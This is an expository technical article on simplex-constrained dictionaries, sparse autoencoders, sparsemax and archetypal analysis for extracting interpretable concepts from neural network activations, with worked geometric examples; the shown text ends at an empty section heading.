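# Simplex-constrained dictionaries for extracting concepts from neural network activations

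## What does it mean to describe an activation as a mixture of vertices?

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a language model or each patch of a photograph in a vision model. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Concept extraction is the attempt to describe these points in terms a person can understand, such as "Arabic script" or "ear of a dog".

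Simplex-constrained dictionaries describe an activation as a weighted average of learned reference points, called *vertices*. For example, an activation might be 25% one vertex, 25% another and 50% a third. Sparse autoencoders, which are more common, also add up learned vectors, but their weights can be any non-negative numbers and don't have to sum to 1.

The individual numbers in an activation are poor candidates for concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats them as the typical case.

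Two hypotheses guide most of the search for concepts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for both. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Adding that direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour, and projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer has many more such directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and each neuron contributes to several of them. Neither hypothesis is settled. Some concepts behave like single directions, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points to the days of the week, which earlier work found arranged in a circle. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding them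 does not establish it.

### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

Several methods of concept extraction, invented separately, turn out to solve the same problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X. Then look for a dictionary D, whose rows are the *atoms*, and a matrix Z, whose rows are the *codes*, such that

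X ≈ ZD

with as little squared error as possible. Each row of Z lists how much of every atom goes into one activation. Left like this, the problem has endless solutions, because one can mix or rescale the atoms and undo the change in the codes. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D, and those constraints decide what an atom can mean.

In k-means clustering, each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each atom is the centre of a cluster and each activation is reconstructed as its nearest centre. According to the 2023 paper, this keeps reconstructions close to real data but allows only one concept per activation. Principal component analysis (PCA), at the other extreme, requires atoms to be at right angles to one another and allows negative coefficients. This gives the lowest error for a given number of atoms, but the codes have almost no zeros. Non-negative matrix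 factorisation (NMF) falls between the two. It allows no negative entries in Z or D, so atoms can add to each other but never cancel, and they tend to represent parts of things. NMF only applies to non-negative activations.

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off between error and sparsity near the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over ten classes of images. PCA had a relative error of 0.54 and no zeros in its codes, NMF had an error of 0.57 and 44% zeros, and k-means had an error of 0.66 and 95% zeros. NMF's codes were therefore much sparser than PCA's, with only slightly more error. Later methods try to improve on roughly this trade-off.

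### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns a dictionary, usually with many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Classical dictionary learning runs a fresh optimisation to find the code of each activation. An SAE has an encoder that computes the code in one step, which makes it practical on billions of activations:

z = g(Wx + b)

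x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + c

Here x is the activation, z its code, d₁ to dₖ are the atoms and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder consists of the matrix W, the offset b and a function g that sets many of the scores to zero; the decoder is the weighted sum, plus a fixed offset c. In its standard form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

where the first term penalises error and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes entries of the code towards zero. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. The atoms usually have length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink every entry of the code and lengthen the atoms to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making the code any sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms.

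SAE variants differ mainly in g. Suppose the encoder's scores for four atoms are 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 and 0.9.

- ReLU, the function in the original design, replaces negative scores with zero and gives 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0.9.
- JumpReLU also drops positive scores below a threshold that it learns for each atom. With all thresholds at 0.5 the code is 2.0, 0, 0, 0.9.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores, so with k = 1 only the 2.0 survives. BatchTopK, a relative of it, applies the quota to a whole batch of inputs, so that some may use more atoms than others.

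JumpReLU and TopK are partly meant to address shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty. The penalty grows with the size of an entry, so training makes even the entries that belong in the code too small. TopK needs no such penalty, but someone has to choose k, which Barez and colleagues say is usually between 32 and 150.

In all of these variants the codes are non-negative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that, apart from the offset, reconstructions therefore lie in a cone, the set of points reachable from the origin by moving any distance in the directions of the atoms. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) extends this picture to methods that learn their concepts from human labels. If a cone contains a point, it also contains the point ten times as far from the origin in the same direction, so the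 cone has no outer limit.

### From the cone to the triangle

The *simplex* is the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. For codes with three entries, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A *convex combination* of points is a weighted average of them with weights from the simplex, and the *convex hull* of the points is the set of all such averages. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

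Take three vertices in the plane: (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 2) lies inside their triangle, and its weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5:

0.25 · (0, 0) + 0.25 · (4, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 4) = (1, 2)

These weights are also known as the point's barycentric coordinates. No choice of weights produces the point (3, 3), because its coordinates add up to 6 and those of every point in the triangle add up to at most 4. The best approximation is the nearest point of the triangle, (2, 2), which has weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and leaves an error of (1, 1).

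An SAE with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) does not have this problem, because its codes have no upper limit. It gives (3, 3) the code (3, 3) and rebuilds it exactly, and it would do the same for (30, 30). Without an offset, however, it cannot rebuild (−1, 2), because its codes cannot be negative.

The word "atom" means different things in the two methods. In the SAE, an atom is a direction, and the code gives the distance to travel along it. In a weighted average, an atom is a point, and the weights determine where the activation lies among several such points. For example, the vertex (0, 0) would be useless as a direction, but it is a corner of the triangle, and (1, 2) has a quarter of its weight there.

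K-means is a strict special case of a simplex-constrained dictionary. It gives each activation a code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which is a corner of the simplex. Allowing codes from the rest of the simplex still describes an activation by reference points, but lets it combine several concepts.

### Where the constraint sits

Phrases like "convex" and "archetypal" are ambiguous, because the constraint can apply to the codes, to the dictionary or to both.

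| Design | Codes | Atoms | Where reconstructions can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | non-negative | anywhere | the cone of the atoms |
| Weights in the simplex | non-negative, sum to one | anywhere | the convex hull of the atoms |
| Atoms in the hull of the data | non-negative | convex combinations of activations | the cone of those atoms |
| Both | non-negative, sum to one | convex combinations of activations | inside the convex hull of the data |

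(The table leaves out any fixed offset, which moves the whole region without changing its shape.)

SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues propose, has its *weights in the simplex*. They observe that ReLU replaces a vector of scores with the nearest vector that has no negative entries, and TopK with the nearest one that also has at most k non-zero entries. SpaDE instead uses a function called sparsemax, which replaces the scores with the nearest point in the simplex. The Sparsemax SAE in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function in a different encoder. In both methods, training can put the atoms anywhere, including where no activation falls.

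*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse and keeps the atoms in the hull of the data, making each one a convex combination of real activations. The codes are those of an ordinary SAE and can sum to anything, so a reconstruction can still fall outside the hull of the atoms. If (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both activations and atoms, then 0.75 of each gives (3, 3) exactly, with coefficients that sum to 1.5.

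*Both* constraints hold in archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman proposed in 1994. Each vertex is an average of data points, and each data point is approximated by an average of vertices. Together, the constraints make every reconstruction a weighted average of real activations, which neither guarantees alone. If the dictionary is D = AX, where each row of A lies in the simplex, then a reconstruction is zD = (zA)X, and the entries of zA are again non-negative and sum to one. K-means reconstructions are also averages of real activations, since the centre of a cluster is the plain average of its members.

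Labels in the literature do not always follow these distinctions. Rocchi and colleagues list the Archetypal SAE under "Archetypal Analysis", although it lacks half of the original constraint. AAnet, a neural version of archetypal analysis that appears in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)*, fits the table badly because its encoder and decoder are non-linear. Its weights lie in a simplex, but the averaging happens in the autoencoder's internal space, so the result need not be an average of points in activation space.

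### Measuring the result

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and found none satisfactory. Researchers use several instead, and four of them matter for comparing simplex methods with SAEs.

*Normalised squared error* is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over inputs and divided by some measure of the activations' size. Hindupur and colleagues divide by the variance of the activations that belong to a concept, so always guessing the concept's mean would score 1, and a score of 0.2 means that the code accounts for 80% of the variance. If the divisor is squared length instead, the triangle's approximation of (3, 3) has an error of 2/18, or about 0.11. Figures from two papers are comparable only if they use the same divisor and the same activations.

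*L0* is the number of non-zero entries in a code, usually averaged over inputs; a lower L0 means a sparser description. L0 is not fully comparable between the two designs. The point (1, 2) has an L0 of 3 in the triangle and 2 in the SAE, because the vertex at the origin has non-zero weight but adds nothing to the sum. A code in the simplex also has at least one non-zero entry, whereas an SAE's code can be all zeros.

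The *change in the model's loss* tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information the network uses. To measure it, one replaces x with x̂ at the chosen layer, runs the remaining layers and compares the loss with that of the untouched model. In language models the loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives low probability to the actual next token. The change in loss can vary independently of the squared error, presumably because later layers are more sensitive to some errors than to others. When Wang and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a language model, the normalised error on web text was almost the same with 3,072 atoms as with 12,288 (0.051 and 0.050), but the loss changed by 0.586 and 0.928 respectively. Faithfulness covers both the activation and the behaviour that depends on it, so squared error alone is not enough to establish it.

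The *F1 score* concerns meaning. It treats one entry of the code as a detector of one concept and combines two rates: precision, the share of the inputs activating the entry that really contain the concept, and recall, the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the entry. The formula is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

so a perfect detector scores 1, and a low value of either rate drags the score down. Bricken and colleagues give a good example of what lies behind such a number. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one particular entry was active, a precision of 0.81. Its recall suffered because it stayed silent on some examples of the common prefix "al-", where a different entry took over.

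F1 depends a good deal on the threshold for counting an entry as active. For that same entry, the share of Arabic script was 25% when it was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active. Hindupur and colleagues count anything above one millionth as active, so a trace of activity on the wrong input lowers the score as much as a strong response does. F1 also requires labelled examples of the concept, so it can't be computed for concepts nobody has labelled.

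## What changes when the weights must sum to one?

When the weights lie in the simplex, the vertices limit how long a reconstruction can be, even if training may put them anywhere. A weighted average of points is never further from the origin than the furthest of them. With vertices v₁ to v_K and weights w₁ to w_K,

‖w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K‖ ≤ the largest ‖vᵢ‖

So the vertices cannot all have length one, as SAE atoms usually do, or no reconstruction could be longer than one.

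### A bounded region

The same limit applies along every direction. Take a vector u of length one and measure how far each point extends along it, written u·x for the activation. A weighted average extends no further along u than the furthest vertex does, so any excess is error that no choice of weights can remove:

‖x − x̂‖ ≥ u·x − the largest u·vᵢ

The earlier triangle has corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). If u points in the direction (1, 1), the activation (3, 3) extends 4.24 along u and the furthest vertices extend 2.83, so the error is at least 1.41. This is the distance from (3, 3) to (2, 2), the nearest point of the triangle. For (30, 30) the error is at least 39.6. For any activation outside the hull, the best choice of u gives a lower bound equal to the distance to the hull, and an encoder that picks its weights badly will have a larger error.

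How much this limit matters depends on where the vertices are. A large enough triangle encloses any finite set of points in the plane, and in d dimensions d + 1 vertices can enclose any finite set of activations. That many vertices can therefore always reconstruct the training data exactly, though they may lie far from all of it. The limit matters when there are fewer than d + 1 vertices, because the hull then has no volume in d dimensions, or when a new activation falls outside the hull. An SAE can avoid both this limit and the gaps in its cone. For example, atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) give a cone that covers the whole plane, including (−1, 2), which the first two atoms alone could not reach.

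In return, the weights do not depend on where the origin is. If every vertex and every activation moves by the same vector t, the weights stay the same, because

w₁(v₁ + t) + … + w_K(v_K + t) = (w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K) + t

when the weights sum to one. The point (1, 2) has weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 in the triangle, and it keeps them if everything moves by (10, 10). The SAE with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) would change its code from (1, 2) to (11, 12), unless its offset moved too. A simplex-constrained dictionary needs no separate offset, since the vertices can absorb it.

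### Converting a sparse code into a simplex code

As long as an SAE's codes are bounded, a simplex-constrained dictionary can reproduce them exactly. Suppose no code has entries that add up to more than c. Multiply every atom by c, divide every entry of the code by c, and add a vertex at the origin to take the weight that is left over:

vᵢ = c·dᵢ and wᵢ = zᵢ/c

v₀ = 0 and w₀ = 1 − (z₁ + … + z_K)/c

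The new weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the reconstruction is unchanged because the factors of c cancel. If the SAE has an offset, it is added to every vertex, including v₀. L0 rises by at most one. The reverse direction needs no conversion because weights in the simplex are already non-negative coefficients.

Hindupur and colleagues prove a version of this as Theorem D.8 in their appendix. They keep the atoms at length one and shrink the data instead, multiplying every activation by κ, which is one divided by the largest code sum in the dataset. They also add an all-zeros atom, whose weight brings each sum up to one. The two constructions differ only in units, with c = 1/κ. They describe the original code z as "unconstrained", but the proof works only if z is non-negative. The code (2, −1), for instance, sums to 1, so the construction would leave it unchanged, with a negative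 weight. Adding the opposite of every atom to the dictionary fixes this by turning negative coefficients into positive ones, but it doubles the number of atoms.

The result is about what a dictionary can represent, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the converted dictionary or that an encoder will return the converted weights. The bound c also comes from a particular dataset, so a new activation can exceed it. If c is 6, an activation with the code (4, 4) would give the origin a weight of −1/3, and the conversion would fail because weights can't be negative.

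The converted code is also harder to interpret, because a single outlier in the data can change the weights of every other activation. Take the ReLU code from the earlier example, (2.0, 0.3, 0, 0.9), which sums to 3.2. With c = 4, the weights are 0.5, 0.075, 0 and 0.225, with 0.2 left for the origin. If one unusual activation elsewhere in the data has a code sum of 32, c has to be 32. The weights in the example then fall to about 0.063, 0.009, 0 and 0.028, and 90% of the mixture is the origin, which stands for no concept. The ratios between the concepts stay the same.

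The vertices are 32 times as long as the original atoms, so they may lie far from any activation and resemble no real example. In effect they are directions again, and the simplex constraint only changes how the weights are written. Making the vertices recognisable reference points requires more than exact reconstruction.

### Why the L1 penalty stops working

On the simplex the entries of a code are non-negative and their total is one, so the L1 penalty of the standard SAE is

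λ(|w₁| + … + |w_K|) = λ

for every possible code. It adds the same constant whether one vertex has all the weight or a thousand share it. Raising λ from 0 to 1,000 makes no difference to which code is best.

Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues (2020), in *K-Deep Simplex*, give this problem as their reason for using a different penalty, which depends on the distance to each vertex. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026), which prunes ensembles of prediction models, calls it the "L1-Simplex Paradox". Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016) treat it most thoroughly in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, showing that no convex penalty can promote sparsity on the simplex.

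An example with two vertices shows why a convex penalty doesn't favour sparse codes on the simplex. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint of two points than the average of its values at those points. The code (0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if a convex penalty equals 1 at both corners, it is at most 1 at the mixture. A penalty that favours sparsity would have to be higher at the mixture than at the corners.

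Non-convex penalties can do this. Li and colleagues propose the negative or the inverse of the squared length of the weight vector. The inverse has a convenient reading:

1/(w₁² + … + w_K²)

equals k when k vertices share the weight equally, so it acts as a smooth version of L0. For weights of 0.65 and 0.35 it is 1.83, and for 0.98 and 0.02 it is 1.04, where L0 would be 2 in both cases. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* uses the negative version to get weights that are exactly zero. The disadvantage of both is that optimisation can settle in a local minimum, which depends on where it starts.

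Another option is to drop the sum constraint, apply the L1 penalty to non-negative coefficients, and then divide them by their sum. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this had considerably larger estimation error than simply minimising the error over the simplex. They recommend minimising over the simplex instead and then removing small weights. Their problems included portfolio choice and density estimation, with a dictionary that was known in advance. Learning a dictionary for neural activations is harder, so their ranking of the methods may not carry over.

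Their theory does show that the constraint is useful on its own. Requiring the weights to sum to one is stricter than capping their L1 norm at one, so the constraint already has part of the penalty's effect. If the dictionary meets a certain condition, minimising the error over the simplex recovers a sparse set of true weights about as accurately as the best methods can. The estimate may still have many more non-zero weights than the true set, most of them presumably small.

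Losing the L1 penalty also removes its main side effect since, as Hindupur and colleagues point out, the penalty cannot shrink a code whose L1 norm is fixed. However, a hull that is too small has a similar effect on the reconstruction. In the triangle example, (3, 3) is reconstructed as the shorter (2, 2).

### How many vertices does a point need?

Even without a penalty pushing the weights towards zero, geometry limits how many nonzero weights are needed. Carathéodory's theorem (1911) states that any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions can be written as a convex combination of at most d + 1 points of that set, so an activation inside the dictionary's convex hull needs at most d + 1 vertices, however large the dictionary is.

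The proof is a recipe for removing vertices. Add a fourth vertex, (4, 4), to the triangle, which makes it a square. The point (1, 2) can now have the weights

0.35 on (0, 0), 0.15 on (4, 0), 0.4 on (0, 4) and 0.1 on (4, 4).

In a square, the two diagonals have the same midpoint, so (0, 0) + (4, 4) = (4, 0) + (0, 4). Moving the same amount of weight from each end of one diagonal to each end of the other therefore changes neither the point nor the total weight. Subtracting 0.1 from the weights of (0, 0) and (4, 4) and adding 0.1 to each of the other two gives weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the fourth vertex is no longer used. A similar exchange is possible whenever more than d + 1 vertices have positive weight, so one can repeat the step until at most d + 1 remain.

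This guarantee is weak for interpretability. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the theorem allows up to 769 non-zero weights, whereas TopK SAEs usually have 32 to 150 active atoms. Almost every point in a full-dimensional hull needs all 769 for exact reconstruction, because any 768 vertices span a region with no volume and a finite dictionary of any size has only finitely many such groups of vertices.

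Nearly the same result holds for SAEs. The version of the theorem for cones limits the number of atoms needed to d, and almost every point of a full-dimensional cone needs that many. Both methods can be much sparser only if the activations lie on or near low-dimensional pieces of the region, or if some error is acceptable. For example, if a group of activations lies in the hull of five vertices, each activation needs at most five nonzero weights.

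Accepting some error can save a lot. Suppose an activation x has an exact code with many non-zero weights. Draw k vertices at random, using the weights as probabilities, and take their plain average. The expected squared error is

(w₁‖v₁ − x‖² + … + w_K‖v_K − x‖²)/k

so at least one possible draw does that well or better. The number of dimensions does not appear. With k = 32, the squared error need be no more than about 3% of the weighted average squared distance from the activation to its vertices. If the vertices are close to the data, that may be a good approximation. If they lie far outside, as they can after the conversion above, 3% of a very large number may still be too much.

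The simplex permits sparse codes but does not determine which activations get them. A code can have any L0 from 1 up to the number of vertices, since corners use one vertex, edges two, triangular faces three, and so on. Hindupur and colleagues chose the simplex partly because it lets different activations use different numbers of vertices.

### One point, many codes

The square also shows that weights need not be unique. The point (1, 2) has had two codes so far, and a third uses 0.5 of (0, 0), 0.25 of (0, 4) and 0.25 of (4, 4). Any weighted average of these codes also gives (1, 2), so the point has infinitely many codes.

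If there are at most d + 1 vertices and none is an affine combination of the others, each point of the hull has exactly one set of weights, its barycentric coordinates in the strict sense. If there are K > d + 1 vertices, the weights must satisfy d equations to match the activation and one more to sum to one, which leaves K − d − 1 degrees of freedom for any point in the interior. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 24,576 atoms on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. With 24,576 vertices, the weights for an activation inside the hull could vary in 23,807 independent ways without changing the reconstruction.

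Some of these alternative codes share no vertices. The centre of the square, (2, 2), is half (0, 0) and half (4, 4), and it is also half (4, 0) and half (0, 4). Radon's theorem guarantees that any d + 2 vertices can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and a point in the overlap has a code from each group. If the four corners stood for four concepts, the two codes for (2, 2) would explain the same activation with entirely different concepts. Both codes have zero error and an L0 of 2, so neither measure distinguishes them.

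An SAE with more atoms than dimensions can also represent the same activation with many different codes, but the L1 penalty usually selects the one with the smallest sum. On the simplex all the sums are equal, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as the distance penalty of Tasissa and colleagues or the encoder itself, which returns one code per activation. So when a large dictionary describes an activation as 40% one vertex, that figure depends on how the encoder chooses between codes as well as on the activation.

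### From scores to weights

An encoder produces a score for each vertex, and these scores can be negative and sum to anything. Softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Exponentials are always positive, so every vertex gets a nonzero weight and L0 always equals the size of the dictionary. Setting small weights to zero afterwards would require choosing a cut-off and correcting the remaining weights so that they sum to one again.

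Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed sparsemax as an alternative. It finds the weights that minimise

‖w − s‖² subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_K = 1

The solution has a simple form. Suppose two weights are both positive. Moving a little weight from one to the other must not reduce the distance, which is only possible if both weights differ from their scores by the same amount. Call that amount τ. Every positive weight is then sᵢ − τ, and the vertices with zero weight are those with scores of τ or less, so

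wᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

If k vertices have positive weight, the sum constraint fixes the threshold:

τ = (sum of the k largest scores − 1)/k

When the scores are sorted from high to low, k is the largest integer for which 1 + k · (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the first k scores.

Suppose the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The test succeeds for k = 2, because 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 is greater than 2.1. It fails for k = 3, because 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 is less than 2.2, and it also fails for k = 4. So k is 2, the threshold τ is (2.1 − 1)/2 = 0.55, and the weights are 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. The calculation looks like a ReLU with an offset, except that the offset depends on all the scores together. Adding 10 to every score would raise τ by 10 and leave the weights unchanged, whereas it would make all four outputs of a ReLU positive.

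Multiplying the scores has a large effect, however:

| Scores multiplied by | Sparsemax weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.299, 0.278, 0.227, 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | 0.443, 0.328, 0.148, 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.591, 0.324, 0.065, 0.020 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.761, 0.229, 0.009, 0.001 |

Sparsemax gives all the weight to one vertex as soon as the highest score leads the next by at least 1. The lead here is 0.3, so any multiplier above 3.33 is enough. Softmax only approaches that result as the multiplier grows without limit. When the scores are small, sparsemax is dense too, and when they are all equal, both functions spread the weight evenly.

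The reason for this sensitivity appears when one expands the squared distance. Minimising it is the same as maximising

w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K − ½(w₁² + … + w_K²)

The first part favours putting all the weight on the highest score, and the second favours spreading it out. Larger scores strengthen only the first part. The scale of the scores therefore affects how many weights are zero, as λ does in a standard SAE and k does in TopK. SpaDE learns a multiplier during training, and the Sparsemax SAE divides its scores by the square root of the activation's dimension. Neither needs a penalty to produce zeros.

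Exact zeros also affect training. Martins and Astudillo derive how the weights respond to a small change in one score. If k vertices are active, raising one active score by 0.1 raises its own weight by 0.1 · (1 − 1/k) and lowers each of the other active weights by 0.1/k. In the example, raising 1.2 to 1.3 changes the weights from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.70 and 0.30. A small change in an inactive score leaves the weights the same, so the encoder gets no signal from that activation about whether the vertex should have been active. With softmax, every score receives at least a faint signal. When k = 1, the factor 1 − 1/k is zero and no score receives a signal, so scores that are too large can stop the encoder from learning, although the active vertex can still move.

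Sparsemax finds the point of the simplex nearest to the *scores*, and the resulting weights may not give the point of the hull nearest to the activation. If an encoder scored the corners of the triangle by their dot products with the activation (1, 2), the scores for (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) would be 0, 4 and 8. The highest score is 4 above the next, so sparsemax would put all the weight on (0, 4). The squared error would be 5, even though weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 would rebuild the activation exactly.

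## How does archetypal analysis find vertices, and what has it found inside networks?

Archetypal analysis has no encoder that could pick the wrong weights. It searches directly for the point of the hull nearest to each activation, and it searches for the vertices at the same time. With the activations as the rows of X, it looks for

X ≈ ZD, where D = AX

The rows of Z (the weights) and of A all lie in the simplex, so the constraint applies to both the codes and the dictionary. Each row of A gives the proportions in which to mix the activations to form one vertex, or *archetype*. The method minimizes the total squared error over all such pairs of matrices.

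Archetypal analysis began with a problem in air pollution research, which led to Cutler and Breiman's 1994 paper. Simulating one day of ozone chemistry often took a full day of computing, so researchers could simulate only a few days and wanted "prototypical" ones (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*).

### Alternating between weights and vertices

Finding Z and A together is a non-convex problem, and an algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. With either matrix held fixed, however, finding the other is convex. The standard algorithm therefore alternates:

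1. Hold the vertices fixed and find the weights that bring each reconstruction as close as possible to its activation.
2. Hold the weights fixed and find the vertices with the least squared error, ignoring the constraint on A.
3. Replace each of these vertices with the nearest convex combination of activations, and return to step 1.

A small example has six activations on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two vertices that start at 1 and 4. Step 1 reconstructs the activations from 1 to 4 exactly. The activation at 2, for example, gets a weight of 2/3 on the first vertex and 1/3 on the second. The activations at 0 and 5 are outside the vertices' hull and each have an error of 1, so the total squared error is 2. Step 2 moves the vertices to about 0.53 and 4.47. Both are still between 0 and 5, so step 3 does not change them, and recomputing the weights reduces the error to 0.55. The next round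 moves the vertices to about 0.21 and 4.79, and later rounds move them closer to 0 and 5, where the error is zero.

With real data, the choice of initial vertices can matter a good deal. Cutler and Breiman drew them at random from the data. A later method, FurthestSum, draws one data point at random and then repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance from those already chosen. Alcacer and colleagues advise running the whole procedure several times.

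### Corners and centres

On the same six activations, k-means with two clusters puts its centres at 1 and 4, the middle of each group of three, with a total squared error of 4. Every activation in a cluster pulls on the centre, so the centre ends up at their average. Archetypal analysis puts its vertices at 0 and 5 because activations inside the hull have no error. Only those outside it pull on the vertices, and they pull outwards.

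Cutler and Breiman proved that with a single vertex, the best choice is the mean of the data. With more vertices, up to the number of data points on the boundary of the hull, there is always a best solution whose vertices all lie on that boundary. These vertices can lie on an edge between two activations, so they need not be activations themselves. A variant called archetypoid analysis requires each vertex to be a data point.

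*Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning* (Mørup and Hansen, 2010) describes archetypes as representative "corners" of the data. In the survey's example of three archetypes for handwritten nines, the corners are a narrow upright nine, a narrow sloping one and a wide upright one, and the weights place every other nine somewhere between them. Cluster centres would be averages of ordinary nines, which would look more typical but show less clearly how nines differ.

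In high dimensions, a point can easily be a vertex of a dataset's convex hull. Any 769 activations in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small are, barring coincidences, all vertices of their own hull. Archetypes are informative only because mixtures of a small number of them have to approximate all the activations.

### How many archetypes?

The user has to choose the number of vertices, K. The usual approach is to plot the error against K and look for an elbow, a point after which extra vertices bring little improvement. Alcacer and colleagues add a second test, which is whether separate runs agree. They describe two measures:

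- *Normalised mutual information* compares the weights. For each pair of vertices, one from each run, it averages the product of their weights over all the data points. This gives a table of joint probabilities, and the score reflects how well a vertex in one run predicts a vertex in the other. Identical runs score 1.
- *Archetype similarity* compares the vertices. It pairs each vertex with a close counterpart in the other run, and subtracts the average squared distance between them, divided by the average variance of the data, from 1.

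In one of the survey's examples, chemists had mixed propanol, butanol and pentanol in different, known proportions and measured the magnetic resonance spectrum of each mixture. The error levelled off at three archetypes, separate runs gave consistent results, and the weights corresponded well to the true proportions. In a remote-sensing image of a landscape in Indiana, with 200 wavelengths per pixel, six was the largest number of archetypes that runs recovered reliably. The survey still lists choosing the number of archetypes, K, as an open problem.

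The two constraints also remove much of the freedom in unconstrained dictionary learning to mix the atoms and undo the change in the codes. Suppose that for every vertex, one activation contributes to that vertex and no other, and one activation places all its weight on that vertex. Then any matrix that mixes the vertices and the inverse matrix that corrects the weights must both have no negative entries. This allows only reordering and rescaling, and the sum constraint excludes rescaling. Remixing the vertices therefore cannot give a second valid answer, although the algorithm may still stop at a worse one.

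### AAnet and curved data

Classical archetypal analysis assumes that mixtures lie on straight lines between the vertices. Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*, build data that break this assumption. They mix three archetypes into 10,000 points in eight dimensions and then apply an exponential to one coordinate. If two archetypes have the values 0 and 2 on that coordinate, these become 1 and 7.39. Their equal mixture goes from 1 to 2.72, but the average of the new archetype values is 4.19, so the mixture no longer lies on the straight line between them.

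AAnet, the neural version that appeared in 2019, learns a transformation that is meant to straighten the data out. An encoder f maps each activation into an internal space, where a weighted average of archetypes a₁ to a_K has to approximate it. A decoder g maps the average back:

f(x) ≈ w₁a₁ + … + w_Ka_K

x̂ = g(w₁a₁ + … + w_Ka_K)

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the positions of the archetypes together. Decoding an archetype gives a point g(aᵢ) in activation space, but x̂ is guaranteed to be the weighted average of these points only if g is affine (a linear map plus an offset).

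Because AAnet's decoder can bend the path between two vertices, its weights imply less about the network than the classical method's weights do. Suppose a later layer computes a linear score from the activation, and the score is 0 at one vertex and 10 at another. In the classical method, an equal mixture of the two must score 5. In AAnet, it could score 1 or 9, depending on the shape of the path.

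The weights also become less certain. Suppose AAnet describes some activations by a position t between 0 and 1, with one vertex at each end. A second encoder could output the square root of t instead, and its decoder could start by squaring it. Both versions have the same vertices and reconstructions, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. But an activation with 25% of its weight on the second vertex in one version has 50% there in the other. The architecture or the training may favour one version, but then the percentage partly describes AAnet rather than the network under study.

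Other neural versions face a related problem, which Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Archetypal Analysis*: a learned internal space has no absolute frame of reference. They therefore fix the archetypes in advance at the corners of a simplex and train the encoder to fit the data to them. With K archetypes, the internal space must then have K − 1 dimensions. Microscope images often need many more dimensions than archetypes. Wieser, Siegismund and Steigele (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Archetypal Analysis for Phenotype Discovery in High Content Imaging*, report that the design gives weak representations and ambiguous archetypes for these images, so they replace the simplex with a sphere.

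### Archetypes in trained networks

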